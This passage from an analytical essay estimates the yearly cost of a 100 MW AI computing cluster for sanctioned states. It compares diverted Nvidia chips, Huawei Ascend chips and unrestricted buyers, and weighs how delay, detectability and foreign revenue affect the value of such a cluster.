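The mark-ups on diverted chips come from two reports about the same Nvidia server, which has eight B300 chips. The Next Web (2026) compares a price of about $1 million in China with an American list price of around $550,000, a mark-up of about 80%. OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market* compares $1.1 million with about $400,000, a mark-up of about 175%. The black-market prices are similar, so most of the gap between the mark-ups comes from uncertainty about what an ordinary customer pays.

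Nobody has published what Russian buyers pay for Huawei's Ascend chips, so the mark-ups on Chinese chips come from estimates for broader categories of goods. One is the lower end of Simola's range for sanctioned Chinese goods, and the other is Emlinger and Lefebvre's rounded figure for strategic goods from neutral countries.

A one-year delay is a guess at what a well-prepared buyer could manage. The Tianhe-2 upgrade was three years late. A 100 MW cluster needs around 50,000 of Nvidia's current chips, and collecting them would take 28 months at the rate Russia seems to have received servers in mid-2024. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) reports that the number of GPU servers reaching Russia through unofficial imports, once in the thousands, has since fallen sharply.

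The calculation spreads the purchase price over the life of the equipment:

yearly cost = a(5) × H(1 + m) + a(15) × B(1 + r)^d + R

cost per usable H100 equivalent = yearly cost / (N × u)

H is the normal price of the hardware, m the mark-up, B the $1.4 billion for the building and its equipment, r the interest rate and d the delay in years. N is the nominal number of H100 equivalents and u the utilisation. a(n) is the yearly payment that repays one dollar over n years with interest, which equals r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). The calculation assumes that the chips last five years and the building 15.

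| Interest rate | a(5) for hardware | a(15) for the building |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.237 | 0.103 |
| 10% | 0.264 | 0.131 |
| 18% | 0.320 | 0.196 |

R is the yearly running cost. Power costs about $59 million a year at Epoch AI's American electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and an average load of 71%. In the table, R is $100 million to allow for repairs and staff.

The formula adds the cost of delay only to the building, because it assumes that the owner pays for chips as they arrive and uses them immediately. In the unfavourable case for diverted chips, the hardware costs 0.320 × $3.0 billion × 2.75, or $2.64 billion a year, and the building costs 0.196 × $1.4 billion × 1.18³, or $0.45 billion a year.

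| Case | Hardware per year | Building per year | Total per year, with running costs | Usable H100 equivalents | Yearly cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, favourable | $712 million | $144 million | $956 million | 92,800 | $10,300 |
| Unrestricted, unfavourable | $791 million | $202 million | $1,093 million | 69,600 | $15,700 |
| Diverted, favourable | $1,282 million | $153 million | $1,535 million | 81,200 | $18,900 |
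| Diverted, unfavourable | $2,638 million | $452 million | $3,190 million | 58,000 | $55,000 |
| Chinese, favourable | $798 million | $153 million | $1,051 million | 28,800 | $36,500 |
| Chinese, unfavourable | $1,688 million | $452 million | $2,240 million | 19,200 | $116,700 |

Usable compute from diverted chips therefore costs about 1.8 to 3.5 times what an unrestricted buyer pays, when the sanctioned and unrestricted buyers are both in their favourable case or both in their unfavourable case. Usable compute from Chinese chips costs 3.5 to 7.4 times what the unrestricted buyer pays. The Chinese cluster is cheaper to run each year than the cluster of diverted chips, but it does far less work.

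For the unrestricted buyer, the favourable total is about 12% above Epoch AI's model, which gives $850 million a year for 100 MW. The cost of the diverted chips can be checked against rents in China, where companies pay up to 190,000 yuan a month for B300 servers, according to Particle.news. If that figure is for one server, and a B300 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, the top rent is roughly $2 an hour per H100 equivalent. That falls between the costs of the two diverted cases, which are $1.50 and $3.10 an hour before allowing for idle time.

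The Chinese figures are less certain because Huawei owns the Horinger site and makes the chips used there, so there is no sale price. If the site used only Ascend 910Cs, 100 MW would hold about 60,000 of them. *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, in Mint, gives the latest price as about 110,000 yuan each, so the cards would cost only about $1 billion. If servers and networking brought the hardware to $1.5 billion, the favourable case would fall from $36,500 to about $26,000.

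A new buyer may not be able to get the 910C, though, because Huawei makes it with foreign memory that is running out. Epoch AI projects that a Horinger building filled with 950DTs will have only about 27,000 H100 equivalents per 100 MW, and Huawei now charges more than 250,000 yuan for each 950DT. In the unfavourable case, these figures raise the cost to about $207,000. H100 equivalents measure arithmetic speed, but the 950DT moves data roughly as fast as an H100, so it would compare much better in work that depends on memory speed.

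Several assumptions contribute to the high cost of diverted chips. Lowering the mark-up to 80%, lowering the interest rate to 6% or raising utilisation to 70% would each cut the cost from $55,000 to about $39,000. A rich state can lend to itself at low interest, but it can do little about the mark-up. Cutting the delay from three years to one saves only about $2,200. Delay costs more if the chips sit in a warehouse waiting for transformers, because each year of waiting uses up a fifth of their assumed life.

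### The cost of being late

Delay adds little to a cluster's cost but leaves it much further behind the leading systems. If those systems grow by a factor of g each year, opening a cluster of fixed size d years late divides its size relative to them by g^d. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, which makes g about 2.5.

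Growth since then has been faster. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth of 3.3 times a year, though it is based on less than two years of data. Epoch AI also reports that the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months.

| What grows | g | One year late | Two years late | Three years late |
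|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading systems, 2019–2025 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 16 |
| Largest site by computing power, since August 2024 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 11 | 35 |
| Largest site by electrical power, since mid-2024 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5 | 12 |
| Planned largest sites, July 2026 to January 2028 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 5 | 11 |

The last row compares Colossus 2 with Meta's planned Hyperion site, which should have 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028. The comparison suggests that growth may slow, but companies could still announce larger sites or open the planned ones late.

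A 100 MW cluster of Nvidia's current chips would have about a tenth of the computing power of Colossus 2. If it opened two years late with the same chips, it would have only 1–2% of the computing power of the largest site at that time. With Chinese chips, the figures would be about 4% and less than 1%.

Delay reduces the value of gas much less than that of a cluster. If an owner sells a cargo two years late at the same price, and could have earned 6% a year on the money, the cargo keeps 89% of its value. Novatek gained on some of its delayed gas when prices rose in 2026. At Pilz and colleagues' growth rate, a cluster that is two years late keeps only 16% of its planned size relative to the leaders. A cluster delayed by 20 months, as long as Arctic LNG 2 waited for its first sale, would lose most of its relative size.

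The formula overstates the loss if the owner can change its chip order while it waits. If chips bought two years later do twice as much work on the same electricity, the gap of 6 shrinks to 3. Tianhe-2's operators gained little from waiting, because their replacement accelerators gave the machine slightly less computing power than originally planned.

Old chips also keep more of their value when new ones are hard to get. In China, servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 roughly tripled in price to as much as 600,000 yuan ($82,000), according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. An owner that already has a cluster is therefore better off than the formula suggests, though this doesn't apply to one that still has to buy chips.

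Unrestricted companies have good reason to keep building quickly. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) compares a grid connection with solar power and on-site gas at American data centres, and finds that getting the computers running earlier is worth more than the differences in energy cost. A sanctioned owner therefore competes with companies willing to pay more for electricity to open sooner.

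### Is a cluster easier to build than a gas plant?

Arctic LNG 2 earned nothing for 20 months because it could not get its gas to foreign customers by tanker. A cluster avoids this problem because it can send its results over a cable, and a government that uses them itself needs no foreign customers.

The owner can also start small and open the campus in stages. Huawei's first AI building at Horinger opened in June 2025 with 42 MW, 20 months after workers began clearing the land. The site reached 170 MW in August 2026, with another building still under construction.

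Horinger also suggests that sanctions need not slow construction much. Its buildings have taken about two years on average from the start of shell construction to full operation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. But Huawei builds in China with its own chips, so its schedule is close to the best that a Russian or Iranian owner could hope for.

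An owner that can't get accelerators has no good alternative. Iran could drill gas wells without Total, but no sanctioned state outside China seems close to making a competitive AI chip. The owner also has to find a way to get accelerators again with every generation of chips.

A large cluster is also difficult to hide. Epoch AI used satellite images to work out when Horinger's buildings opened, looking for moving cooling fans, water vapour and parked cars. Weaker chips make hiding harder, because a Chinese-chip cluster would need roughly 320–360 MW to match the usable compute of an unrestricted 100 MW cluster. Satellite images can show investigators which sites to examine and help an enemy choose targets, though they don't reveal which chips are inside.

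A cluster without foreign customers also has no foreign revenue. Arctic LNG 2, by contrast, brought in perhaps $3.4 billion in 11 months of 2026, even though it sold its gas at a discount. The sanctioned clusters in the estimate would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.2 billion a year, much of it in foreign currency. A government can afford that for one cluster, since even the most expensive would cost under $10 billion to build, less than half of Arctic LNG 2's planned price. Building a larger one every few years would be harder to afford.

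A first working cluster is therefore probably easier to build under sanctions than a first working LNG train, but keeping it near the frontier is probably harder than anything Novatek has had to do.

### Does a sanctioned state need a frontier cluster?

A sanctioned state may want only enough computing power to run its ministries, banks and armed forces, rather than the largest cluster. In that case the lateness formula is the wrong measure, because a computer that translates intercepted messages is just as useful after Meta builds a bigger one.

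Running existing models is well within reach. Developers in China and elsewhere publish capable models that anyone can download, so the state could skip the most expensive training. If each usable H100 equivalent produces 1,000 tokens (short words or parts of words) a second and a heavy user needs a million tokens a day, the Chinese-chip cluster, with 19,200 to 28,800 usable H100 equivalents, could serve about 1.7 to 2.5 million heavy users. This estimate depends heavily on the model, but even a tenth of that capacity would cover a large civil service.

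The state could also train a fairly large model. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second at the precision often used for training. If a training run achieves 35% of that, the Chinese-chip cluster could do roughly 6 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 calculations in 100 days. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The Chinese-chip cluster could train a model with three to four times as many calculations as GPT-4, and the diverted cluster could use nine to twelve times as many. Training methods have improved since 2023, so either model could be much better than GPT-4.

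Some evidence suggests that this would work on Chinese hardware. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, close to the 56,000 or so 950DTs that would fit into 100 MW. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether the claim is technically plausible. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects that Chinese developers can train on weaker domestic chips at a higher cost, although DeepSeek's failed run suggests that success is not guaranteed.

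Training and everyday use would compete for the same chips. A 100-day training run would leave no chips for the ministries, and developers usually need many experiments before a successful run. A 100 MW cluster could support a modest national AI programme, but it couldn't test every promising idea at once.

The objection is weaker where the state competes directly with others. If two countries use AI agents to search for flaws in each other's software, the one with 30 times as much computing power can run many more agents and probably use better models. The same applies to automated AI research, which requires many experiments. A cluster that would have been impressive two years earlier may be of little help in these uses.

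By this estimate, a sanctioned state could still use AI for translation, document analysis, programming help, surveillance, and some military planning and cyber operations, and it could adapt published models. A few thousand accelerators would be enough for much of this, and Russia has apparently obtained that many before. A sanctioned state could not expect to train models that match the leaders', and its access to good models would depend on foreign developers continuing to publish them.
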